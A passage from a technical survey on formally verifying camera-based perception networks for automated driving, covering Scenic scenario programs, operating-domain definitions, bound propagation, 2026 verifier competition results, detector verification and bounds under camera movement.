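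Engineers change a scene's content by describing the scene and having a simulator render it, because a formula that adjusts pixel brightness can't add a car or the reflection of its tail lights on a wet road. Modeling camera movement also requires geometry. When there is no formula for a weather effect, blending two rendered images can sometimes replace it.

Placing objects at random doesn't work. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, note that a dozen cars in random positions would face sideways or overlap. Their language, also called Scenic, lets an engineer combine random choices with rules. The following program describes a car ahead in rain at dusk, in the syntax of CARLA's *Scenic* guide:

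```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
param weather = Uniform('SoftRainSunset', 'MidRainSunset', 'HardRainSunset')
model scenic.simulators.carla.model

lane = Uniform(*network.lanes)
ego = new Car on lane.centerline
lead = new Car following roadDirection from ego for Range(15, 40)

require ego can see lead
require (distance to intersection) > 80
```

The first lines load a town and choose one of three weather presets built into CARLA, each with probability one third. The car that carries the camera, `ego`, starts at a random point on the centre line of a random lane. The other car is 15 to 40 m further along the road, with every distance equally likely. The program doesn't specify the car models, so Scenic picks them at random from a list. Each run produces a different scene, and the program defines a distribution over scenes.

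The `require` lines are hard constraints. Scenic discards any scene that violates one and samples again. By default it also discards scenes in which objects overlap or lie outside the simulated area.

Hard constraints can change the distribution in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the town has only two lanes, one 400 m long and one 200 m long, each with an intersection at both ends. The stretch more than 80 m from any intersection is 240 m in the long lane (60% of its length) and 40 m in the short one (20%). The program picks the lanes equally often, but 75% of the scenes that remain after the rejections are in the long lane.

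Scenic also has soft constraints. According to Scenic's *Statements Reference*, `require[0.75]` makes a condition hold in at least 75% of scenes.

A sampled scene is only a list of positions, headings, car models and settings. An interface passes it to CARLA, which places the cars in its three-dimensional town, computes the lighting and renders the view from the ego car.

Scenic attaches no meaning to the `weather` setting and passes it to the simulator, so CARLA determines what "rain" looks like. Fremont and colleagues show one simulator-independent program running in both CARLA and another simulator, LGSVL. Such a program gives the same distribution over scenes in both simulators but different distributions over images, and the network receives only the images.

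The program above describes a still scene. For closed-loop tests, Scenic can also attach behaviours to the cars, such as braking hard within 10 m of an obstacle. When Scenic is used with the VerifAI toolkit, a parameter can have a range without a fixed distribution, and a search program chooses the values.

### From operating conditions to a single test

Engineers classify scenarios by how much they leave unspecified. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "the vehicle follows another car in rain at dusk". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges, such as a gap of 15 to 40 m and one of three rain presets. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 22.4 m in medium rain at a specific point in a specific lane. The Scenic program is a logical scenario with probabilities attached, and each sample from it is a concrete scenario.

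A simulator can only run concrete scenarios, whereas a proof or a failure rate applies to a logical scenario. A description can lose some of its meaning when it is translated between levels. For example, "dusk" might cover anything from low sun to near darkness, but in the program it covers only three presets. Engineers can also start with a concrete scene in which a detector failed and build a logical scenario around it. Scenic's `mutate` command does this by adding random noise to the positions and headings of the objects.

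The ranges in a logical scenario should come from the ODD. ISO 34503, a standard that ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, published for automated driving systems, gives a common list of attributes for writing one. It has three main groups:

- scenery, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces and temporary structures
- environmental conditions, including temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity
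- dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

An ODD can include an attribute, exclude it or allow it only under a condition. If rain is acceptable only in daylight, the permitted combinations of rain and sun altitude don't form a box, and any box that contains them all also contains rain at night. An engineer who verifies that larger box may get a counterexample that the ODD already excludes. The lighting conditions that Li and colleagues found safe for landing didn't form a box either.

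ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle meets where it is deployed. It therefore calls for objective boundaries, a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves the ODD, and tests both inside and outside the ODD. However, a list of attributes doesn't describe images. An ODD might allow rain of up to 5 mm an hour, but CARLA's *1st. World and client* documentation gives rain as an amount from 0 to 100, without a physical unit. Someone has to establish which settings correspond to the permitted rain.

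### Putting the simulator into the proof

Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed making the simulator part of the statement to be proved. Let s be the simulator's complete list of parameters, including the position of every pedestrian. Let g be the simulator, which turns s into an image, and p the perception network. The property is

for every s in S, Φ(s, p(g(s))),

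where S is the set of allowed parameter lists and Φ is the requirement. A typical requirement is that p recovers the parameters to within a tolerance, |s − p(g(s))| ≤ ε.

With the simulator g, nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels, because the images with a pedestrian are those that g draws when the state s contains one. The true state s also becomes an input to the formula, so Mitra and colleagues' objection to using network verifiers on perception contracts doesn't apply to the combination of p and g. However, the proof would cover only pedestrians as g draws them.

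The tolerance lets states share an image only if they lie close together, although Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest that it removes the need for each image to correspond to a single state. Suppose that a parked truck hides a pedestrian, and that s₁ and s₂ differ only in where she stands behind it. Both give the same image, so the network returns the same answer for both. That answer can lie within ε of both s₁ and s₂ only if they are at most 2ε apart. If she could be anywhere along a 10 m truck and ε is 1 m, no network can satisfy the property. The engineer has to leave hidden objects out of the requirement or out of S.

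Their demonstration uses a Python script as the simulator. It draws one-pixel white obstacles on a black square, and the network must output "change direction" whenever an obstacle is in the bottom half. Each pixel is either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸¹ possible 9 × 9 images, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and one logical formula covers them all. The paper's abstract reports that the proof succeeded, but the experiments section gives no results and defers them to a later version.

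The script was so simple that a constraint on the pixels could replace it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave encoding a realistic simulator to future work, and a renderer like CARLA's is far more complicated than the script. CAMUS is therefore more useful for defining what a proof should establish than for obtaining one. One way to make the query manageable is to replace g with a smaller neural network trained to produce the images from a few latent variables.

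### Conditions without a formula

Sometimes an engineer has only recorded images that people have labelled, with no formula or usable simulator. This was true of the Audi network and the condition "the road bends to the right". *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* describes a classifier, called an input property characteriser, that recognises the condition from the perception network's late-layer features.

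The classifier h reads the values z of the neurons in one of the last layers and learns from labelled images to output "right bend" or "no right bend". The verifier looks for values z for which h outputs "right bend" but the remaining layers produce a waypoint far to the left. If no such z exists, the network never produces such a waypoint for an image that h classifies as a right bend. The proof involves only h and the last few layers, so the size of the rest of the network doesn't matter.

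If z could take any value, the verifier would find combinations that no road image produces. The engineers therefore recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values over the training images, and in some cases the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. They limited the proof to these ranges. In the car, a monitor must warn whenever a value falls outside these ranges, because the proof then no longer applies.

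Researchers used images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that a neural network never suggests steering far to the left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead there, and suspected the network itself was at fault.

The guarantee depends on the errors of h. If h mistakes a straight road for a bend, the verifier only has more cases to check. But if h misses a real bend, the proof does not cover that image. Let γ be the share of images on which this happens. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ over the distribution of images, rather than for every image in a set, and engineers can only estimate γ from samples. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 test images show right-hand bends and that h misses 40 of them. The estimate of γ is then 0.4%, but the proof leaves out 2% of the bends.

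The bends that h misses may also be the ones where the network steers wrongly. If glare gives a bend the same late-layer values as a straight road, h outputs "no right bend" and the network steers straight ahead. The proof then doesn't cover the image on which the car leaves its lane. A separate classifier working from the pixels would be less likely to make the same error, but the verifier would have to analyse both networks in full.

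The method also needs the late layers to contain the relevant information. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the trained classifier did little better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a network tends to discard information its output doesn't depend on.

### How descriptions go wrong

A description can include combinations of conditions that never occur. CARLA has separate settings for clouds, rain, puddles, wetness, fog and the sun, so letting each vary independently over its full range allows heavy rain from a clear sky onto a dry road. Presets avoid this, as do constraints that link the settings. The frequencies of weather conditions can be just as unrealistic. If a program doesn't set the weather, Scenic chooses uniformly among all of CARLA's presets, which matches the climate of few real places.

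The Scenic program above has a similar fault. CARLA's street lights come on automatically at night, but according to its documentation, users have to switch on vehicle lights themselves. The program doesn't switch them on, so the car ahead drives through the rain at dusk with its tail lights off. A detector that relies on tail lights would look worse than it is, and one that confuses tail lights with traffic signals would look better than it is.

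Missing factors are harder to notice. Changing the weather in CARLA, for example, affects what the sensors record but not the physics, so a car brakes as well in a downpour as on a dry road. This does not matter when a test checks single images, but in a closed-loop test, a late detection that would cause a crash on a wet road may appear harmless. In *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia (2021) ranks the unknowns in an environment model from easiest to hardest: parameter values, the behaviour of other agents, and which objects are present. Giving each parameter a range of values addresses only the first.

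A simulated scene can also look right to a person and still differ from what a real camera would record. By default, CARLA's source code stops the brightness of a setting sun from falling below 5% of its overhead value, although a comment in the code gives the real figure as 0.4%, or about 400 lux against 100,000. The simulated sun is therefore more than twelve times too bright at the horizon. In real sunset light, a camera would need a longer exposure or more amplification, which adds blur or noise that the network may never have encountered in simulation.

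Finally, engineers may choose a range because the solver can handle it. Suppose that a verifier succeeds for fog densities β up to 0.003, which corresponds to 1 km of visibility, and runs out of time above that. Meteorologists call mist "fog" only when visibility drops below roughly 1 km, so a report that the network is "verified against fog" would be accurate about the formula, but the proof would cover hardly any fog. To prevent this, engineers can take the range from the ODD, in physical units, before they run the verifier. If the proof fails on that range, they can still shrink the ODD to fit, as Li and colleagues did for the landing aircraft, provided that the vehicle can detect when it has left the smaller ODD.

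## Proving a property for every strength of a change in light or weather

When a formula gives the image for every strength of a change, a verifier can try to prove that the network's output stays within required limits at all of those strengths at once. The most successful tools use bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes bounds that the output can't exceed. These bounds are usually wider than the output's true range, and a verifier can prove a requirement only if they are narrow enough.

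### Bounds on a very small network

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows where the extra width comes from. Suppose that it sees two pixels of road, and that the edge of a shadow slides off the second pixel and onto the first. One number s, from 0 to 1, measures how far the shadow has moved:

x₁ = 0.8 − 0.5s
x₂ = 0.3 + 0.2s

The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

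h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)
y = h₁ − h₂

Let y be the error, in metres, that the shadow causes in the estimated lane position. A shadow doesn't move the lane, so y should be 0. Suppose the engineer tolerates an error of up to 0.25 m in either direction.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, records only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
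|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.4 | 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |

The result, [−0.5, 0.3], is too wide to prove the requirement. One reason is that the intervals allow x₁ = 0.8 with x₂ = 0.5, a pair that the moving shadow never produces. The network outputs −0.4 for that pair, so no verifier that treats the pixels as independent could prove the requirement. The rest of the excess width comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as independent too. No pair of pixel values in these ranges produces an output of −0.5 or 0.3.

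A better method keeps s in the calculation. Substituting the formulas for the pixels gives

x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 = 0.3 − 0.7s
x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 = 0.3 − 0.3s

The second expression is never negative, so h₂ is exactly 0.3 − 0.3s. The first falls from 0.3 to −0.4 as s increases, so its ReLU returns the value unchanged for small s and returns 0 for large s. The verifier encloses this bent function between two straight lines, called a linear envelope. For an input z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be 0 or z, and a common rule chooses 0 if |l| is larger than u and z otherwise, to make the enclosed area smaller.

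Here l = −0.4 and u = 0.3, so the lower line is 0. The upper line is 0.3(z + 0.4)/0.7, which becomes 0.3 − 0.3s when z is replaced by 0.3 − 0.7s. Subtracting h₂ from both lines gives

−0.3 + 0.3s ≤ y ≤ 0

The output therefore lies in [−0.3, 0]. This is much narrower than the first result, but it still doesn't prove that the error stays within 0.25 m.

### Splitting the range

The verifier can now split the range of s at 0.5 and treat each half separately. In the upper half, 0.3 − 0.7s is negative, so h₁ is exactly 0 and y lies in [−0.15, 0]. In the lower half, z runs from −0.05 to 0.3, so the rule now gives z as the lower line. This means y ≥ (0.3 − 0.7s) − (0.3 − 0.3s) = −0.4s, which is at least −0.2. The upper line gives y ≤ −0.3s, which is at most 0. Across both halves, y therefore lies in [−0.2, 0], which proves the requirement.

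The true range is about [−0.171, 0]. The output falls as −0.4s until s reaches 3/7, or about 0.43, and then rises as −0.3 + 0.3s. It is 0 at both s = 0 and s = 1, so a tester who tried only those two values would have measured no error.

This procedure of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting the parts it can't yet decide, and stops if it finds an input that violates the requirement. Proving that y never falls below −0.18 takes five pieces, with the shortest close to s = 3/7. If the engineer tolerated only 0.15 m, the verifier could report s = 0.4 as a counterexample, because the output there is −0.16.

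Verifiers can also split on a neuron. In this network, one case assumes that 0.3 − 0.7s is at least 0, and the other that it is at most 0. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the bounds are exact. This method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs and therefore finitely many cases. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, define a complete verifier as one that confirms a property whenever it holds. An incomplete verifier, such as a single pass of bound propagation, may answer "unknown" about a true property. Completeness assumes unlimited time because the number of cases grows exponentially, as described earlier.

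Better envelopes reduce the need for splitting. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can search for the best slope. In the small network, α = 3/7 gives a lower limit of −0.171 for every s, which is exact without splitting. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, finds such slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps that improve the bound.

Ladner and colleagues report results that indicate how much branching adds in practice. The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then runs bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so branching may not explain the whole difference.

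### Putting the change in front of the network

Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues described earlier, adds the change to the network as extra layers that take the strength of the change as input. These layers can be complicated because the method needs only a straight line above and below each function in them. For hue, a colour's position on the colour wheel, a single layer of ReLUs can convert the strength into red, green and blue values.

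Mohapatra and colleagues compared this with converting the change into pixel noise. They computed the smallest and largest value each pixel could take and let the pixels vary independently, as in the interval calculation above. The averages below are for a small traffic-sign classifier with four layers of 256 neurons. The first four columns give the largest change they could prove harmless, and the last gives the smallest change at which a grid of tests found an error.

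| Change (full scale) | Same noise limit for all pixels | Separate limit for each pixel | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Error found by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (0 to 6) | 0.015 | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

For lightness, the extra layers and splitting raised the maximum strength of change covered by the proof from 0.005 to 0.332. The true limit is at most 0.365, so a perfect verifier could have raised it by only about another 10%. The network and its images were far smaller than those used in a car, but the comparison is fair because both results came from the same verifier and network.

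Rotation was harder, and without splitting, the method proved the same classifier correct only up to 0.04 degrees on average. This is because, by a theorem in the paper, a single pass of linear bounds that proves a property for a set of images also proves it for every weighted average of those images. Averaging an upright sign with a rotated one gives two faint, overlapping signs. No rotation produces such an image, but the single pass still fails if the network misreads it.

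Mohapatra and colleagues therefore divided the rotation into half-degree intervals, and each interval into 100 parts that shared one set of envelopes to save time. This raised the average rotation the proof reached to 31.5 degrees, compared with an average of 33.4 degrees at which testing found the first error. The gap remained much wider on CIFAR-10 photographs. For one network, the proof reached 14.8 degrees, while testing found the first error at 37.5 degrees.

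The fog formula from the previous section is also curved. At a distance of 50 m, the share of light that reaches the camera is e^(−50β), where β is the fog density. For densities from 0 to 0.03, a straight line between the two ends overestimates this share by 0.14 at the midpoint. If the verifier splits the range in half and uses a separate line for each half, the midpoint errors fall to 0.05 and 0.02. Splitting therefore makes the approximation of the fog more accurate and also tightens the envelopes inside the network.

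Ghalan and colleagues avoid curvature by defining their disturbance as a straight line between two images from the same camera position. A single number therefore sets the disturbance's strength, and each pixel changes in proportion to that number, as in the small network.

Splitting works best with one or two strengths. If each strength needs 10 pieces, one strength takes 10 passes through the network, two take 100, and five take 100,000. A proof that covers fog, sun height, rain, wet road and camera exposure together is much harder than five separate proofs, but the separate proofs don't cover combinations, such as low sun shining through fog.

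### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The 2026 VNN-COMP competition gives the best comparison of current tools. Its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, with each group worth up to 100 points. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and either proved the property or found a counterexample for 94% of the problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it also came first the year before.

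Vibecheck, a new tool, came second in 2026 with 2,279 points. Its two developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, to write it over two months. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726 points.

The overall percentage includes many problems that have nothing to do with cameras. These are α,β-CROWN's results for the four vision groups closest to driving:

| Network | Image size | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
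|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 32 × 32 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 224 × 224 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the network with 138 million weights mentioned earlier. The transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, have at most 76,000 weights, yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved.

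The two groups aren't equally hard, however. Some VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, whereas the designers of the transformer group removed problems that basic bound propagation could already solve. No tool proved any traffic-sign property. The traffic-sign classifiers use a function that jumps between −1 and 1, which saves energy in a car but is hard to bound tightly with straight lines.

All four groups use pixel noise, so none of these proofs covers fog or darkness. Other groups involve small camera movements and learned image generators. Results are more encouraging when few inputs vary. In an additional track, four tools solved all 39 problems for a traffic-sign detector with only two varying inputs. An engineer can get the same benefit by describing fog with a single strength value, although the verifier still has to bound every layer of the network.

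### What makes a network hard to verify

A ReLU adds error to the bounds only if it can switch on or off within the input range, because it then needs an envelope. The envelope's error passes into the next layer, where it makes more ReLUs appear able to switch. In a deep network, the bounds can become useless long before the output. Splitting the input range into narrower ones tightens the bounds, but an image with many independently varying pixels has too many combinations of ranges to check.

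ReluSplitter, a tool used to make some of the competition's problems, demonstrates the effect by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons can switch while every output stays the same. SuperSimple solved only 52 of the 120 ReluSplitter problems, although α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Two networks that behave identically on the road can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to verify.

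Certified training, which trains a network to have tight bounds, lowers its accuracy. A network that is easier to verify but misses more pedestrians would be a poor choice for a car. One competition group contains networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The standard version for noise of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66% correct over the whole noise range. For noise of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Even with certified training, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems across six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

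A production detector combines all of these difficulties. The competition's YOLO problems use a much smaller network in place of most of the original YOLOv2. It takes 8,112 input values per image, compared with 921,600 for the lane-keeping camera. The pedestrian in the earlier example was 23 pixels tall at 60 m. If that camera's image is 480 pixels high, shrinking it to 52 pixels would make her about 2.5 pixels tall, probably too small for any detector to recognise.

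*ROSAR* (2024), a study of detectors for sonar images, judged that verifying detectors of realistic size, such as YOLOX, was infeasible in most cases, and only attacked them with difficult inputs. The network with the largest input in the competition, about 1.2 million numbers, came from Collins Aerospace. Several tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, but finding a counterexample is much easier than proving a property.

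For full-size detectors, the evidence about weather still comes mainly from tests. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained several detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Bus detection suffered most, while car detection was comparatively stable. Such a comparison can help an engineer choose a detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector works at every strength of fog or rain.

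### Proving that a detector finds an object

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector returns a list of boxes with positions and confidence scores. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, prove that a predicted box still overlaps the correct one enough under noise or a change in brightness or contrast. They use bound propagation to compute an interval for each of the box's four edges, then find the smallest overlap that these intervals allow.

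Suppose the correct box is 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and each predicted edge may be off by one pixel either way. Applying interval rules step by step gives a shared area of at least 8 × 18 = 144 pixels and a combined area of at most 200 + 264 − 144 = 320, where 264 is the area of the largest possible predicted box. The guaranteed minimum overlap score is therefore 144/320 = 0.45, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

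But this combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest, and no single box has both. As in the small network, the calculation failed because it ignored the connection between two quantities. Cohen and colleagues show that the score always rises as an edge moves towards its correct position. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 16 boxes to check. The worst of them is 8 × 18 pixels and scores 144/200 = 0.72, so the property holds.

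The networks in this work return exactly one box for one object, either a handwritten digit or an airport runway. The brightness shift for the runway was at most 0.02, a tenth of the shift in the earlier noon-to-night example.

Real detectors produce many overlapping boxes and need a further step, such as non-maximum suppression, to remove duplicates. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) describes how non-maximum suppression discards boxes with low confidence, keeps the most confident of the rest, deletes any other box that overlaps it too much, and then repeats the process with the remaining boxes. A tiny change in the confidence scores of two overlapping boxes can therefore change which one the detector keeps.

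Non-maximum suppression can undo a proof about the network's raw output. Suppose a verifier has proved that a box with a confidence of 0.6 always contains the whole pedestrian. If a neighbouring box that leaves out the pedestrian's legs has a confidence of 0.7, non-maximum suppression may keep that box and delete the one covered by the proof. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) identifies this problem and replaces non-maximum suppression with a procedure that guarantees that one of the final boxes contains the whole object.

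The YOLO property in the competition concerns only the raw output and requires at least one sufficiently confident box to detect the original object. A network could satisfy it while also reporting a second pedestrian who isn't there, and the car might brake hard unnecessarily. The overlap property allows other dangerous errors. In the earlier example, a box with an overlap of 0.78 placed a pedestrian at 80 m instead of 60 m. Neither property covers what happens from one frame to the next.

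Luo and Liu verify a property closer to what the rest of the software needs. The networks they verify find marked points on an object, such as an aircraft, and other software uses those points to compute the object's position and orientation. Earlier work checked separately that each point stayed near its correct place. Luo and Liu instead set limits on the errors of all the points together, because how much the errors matter depends on how they combine. If their method finds no violation, the property is proved. If it finds one, the result is "unknown", because the method's bounds may include errors that the network never makes.

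Another approach gives a guarantee for a full-size detector without analyzing the network's layers. *Detection as Regression* (2020) runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image can move the median only a limited distance. However, the guarantee is statistical, applies to the median rather than to the original detector, and covers pixel noise rather than weather.

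Verified detection therefore remains limited. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) reports that learned object detectors and pose estimators can so far be verified only for robustness around individual images. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) say that detectors with guaranteed robustness are still at an early stage, and that the difficulties are overlap scores, box coordinates and non-maximum suppression. Their detector limits how fast its classification scores, but not its box coordinates, can change with the image. They evaluate it with attacks instead of proofs.

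### Why verifiers need tests

A verification method can be sound in theory while the program that implements it contains a bug. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but no one can tell a false proof from a real one unless someone finds an input that contradicts it.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 competition, the Marabou verifier appeared to prove every property in the vision transformer group. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. No competing tool had found a counterexample to any of the properties, so the scores alone couldn't reveal the error.

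In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer group, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This may be a real advance, and ACT checks its bounds against sampled runs of the network, which could catch some bugs. But ACT also gave ten wrong answers in other groups, and solved only 49 of 200 problems for a larger group of image classifiers. The transformer problems still mostly exclude images with known counterexamples, and the problems' designers warn that this group may not expose unsound tools. An engineer shouldn't rely on ACT's extra proofs until someone has checked them independently.

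Zhou and colleagues built a better test by training networks with known but well-hidden errors. For each error, they chose an image within the permitted noise and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while classifying other nearby images correctly, so that ordinary searches would miss the error. They then discarded the errors that a stronger search could find, and mixed in problems without planted errors so that tool developers couldn't assume every property was false. The final set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

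The competition now includes a version of this test, which had 60 problems in 2026. α,β-CROWN got one wrong, NeuralSAT got eight wrong, and Vibecheck solved 53 and got none wrong. The wrong answers include invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the whole competition, which is reassuring for a program written largely by an AI, but testing can't show that a program has no bugs.

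As a stronger safeguard, Ladner and colleagues set a long-term goal of requiring every tool to output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check. The checker would only have to follow the steps of a finished proof, so it could be much simpler than the verifier that found the proof. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers.

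## Proving properties under camera movement and in three-dimensional scenes

Unlike a change in lighting, camera movement shifts the scene within the image, so each pixel starts to show a different part of the scene and its value can jump. For the earlier camera with a focal length of 800 pixels, a turn of 1 degree shifts the middle of the image by about 14 pixels. A lane marking 15 cm wide and 20 m away is only 6 pixels wide, so during this turn a pixel can show asphalt, then the marking, then asphalt again. Its brightness goes from 0.6 to 0.9 and back to 0.6, so comparing the first and last images would show no change at that pixel.

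If a verifier records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, every pixel that the marking crosses has the interval [0.6, 0.9], and these pixels form a band about 20 pixels wide. The resulting set contains images with the marking anywhere in the band, or nowhere. The large ball of pixel noise had the same problem. To exclude such images, the verifier must account for how the pixels change together, which depends on the shape of the scene.

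### Flat surfaces

The geometry is simplest for flat surfaces such as traffic signs and road markings. A homography is a formula that relates two views of the same flat surface. It moves the point (u₀, v₀) in the first image to column

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

in the second, and a similar fraction gives the row v. The numbers H depend on the camera's focal length, its movement and the position of the surface. The division creates perspective, which makes the near edge of a sign look larger than the far edge. Earlier verifiers handled only affine changes, such as rotating or shearing the picture, in which the denominator is always 1.

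To draw the new image, a program works backwards and finds the point of the original image that each pixel now shows. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ (a change in yaw), that point lies in column

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ),

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c is the column at the image centre. With f = 800 and a turn of 5 degrees, the central pixel shows a point 70 columns away from its old one. A pixel 200 columns to the right of the centre shows a point 76 columns away.

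Durand and colleagues follow the pixel at row 34, column 47 in an image of a traffic sign. At one angle, it corresponds to row 34.4, column 53.5 of the original image, which falls between pixels, so the program mixes the values of the four nearest ones. As the yaw grows from 0 to 10 degrees, the pixel turns from black to white and then to grey.

This yaw formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat, because turning a camera about its own centre never reveals objects hidden behind others. Moving the camera forwards or sideways can reveal them, and the formula for those movements requires a flat surface at a known distance.

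### Making the bounds sound

Durand and colleagues enclose each pixel's curve between straight lines. For the lower bound, they split the range of angles in two, compute the pixel's value at sample angles, and fit a line just below the samples in each half. Each line may still rise above the curve between samples, so it isn't yet a sound bound.

Let J(ψ) be the height of the line above the curve, which is positive wherever the bound is wrong. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much J can change per degree. Between neighbouring samples ψ₁ and ψ₂, J therefore can't exceed

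(J(ψ₁) + J(ψ₂))/2 + L·|ψ₂ − ψ₁|/2.

Suppose two samples are half a degree apart, J is −0.02 at one and 0 at the other, and L is 0.4 per degree. Between them, J is at most −0.01 + 0.1 = 0.09. The algorithm then samples the midpoint. If J is 0.01 there, applying the rule to each half lowers the limits to 0.045 and 0.055. The algorithm keeps halving until every limit is within a chosen margin, such as 0.01, of the largest violation found. If that violation is still 0.01, lowering the line by 0.02 puts it below the curve at every angle, including those between samples.

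This works only if L is an upper limit on the curve's slope. The homography's denominator can reach zero at a critical angle, where the slope grows without bound. Durand and colleagues derive the slope exactly and show that its largest value must occur at one of a few known angles, so the program checks only those. The critical angles in their experiments were 72 degrees or more, far outside the ranges they verified.

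They pass the bounds to a modified version of VENUS, a complete verifier. All the bounds are functions of the same angle, so the verifier can exclude images in which one pixel has moved and its neighbour has not.

An earlier method by Batten and colleagues fitted and shifted lines in the same way, but it handled only affine changes, so the two methods can be compared only on in-plane rotations. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues cut the time to bound one CIFAR-10 photograph from 910 seconds to 99. For rotations of up to 20 degrees, they cut the time by 40% and produced bounds about 7% tighter. However, CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 × 32 pixels. At the same speed per pixel, bounding one image from the lane-keeping camera would take about eight hours on their laptop, not including the time to verify the network.

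### Results on competition networks and a runway classifier

Durand and colleagues then tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three collections. The table gives the percentage of images for which they proved that the network's answer stays correct throughout the movement.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
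| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Roll and sideways movement gave the best results. Under the paper's assumptions, both are affine changes, which developers often include in training. The angles and distances are approximate because Durand and colleagues had to choose focal lengths that produced reasonable movements.

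The percentages are lower limits, since some proofs may have failed only because the bounds were loose. For the digits, the share proved under yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10, possibly in part because the bounds fit the curve less closely over a wide range. On the traffic signs, the verifier ran out of time in 178 cases, so the zeros don't mean that every sign has a counterexample. The black border that appears when the camera turns past the edge of a photograph doesn't explain the zeros either, since filling it with reflected image content left the traffic-sign results unchanged.

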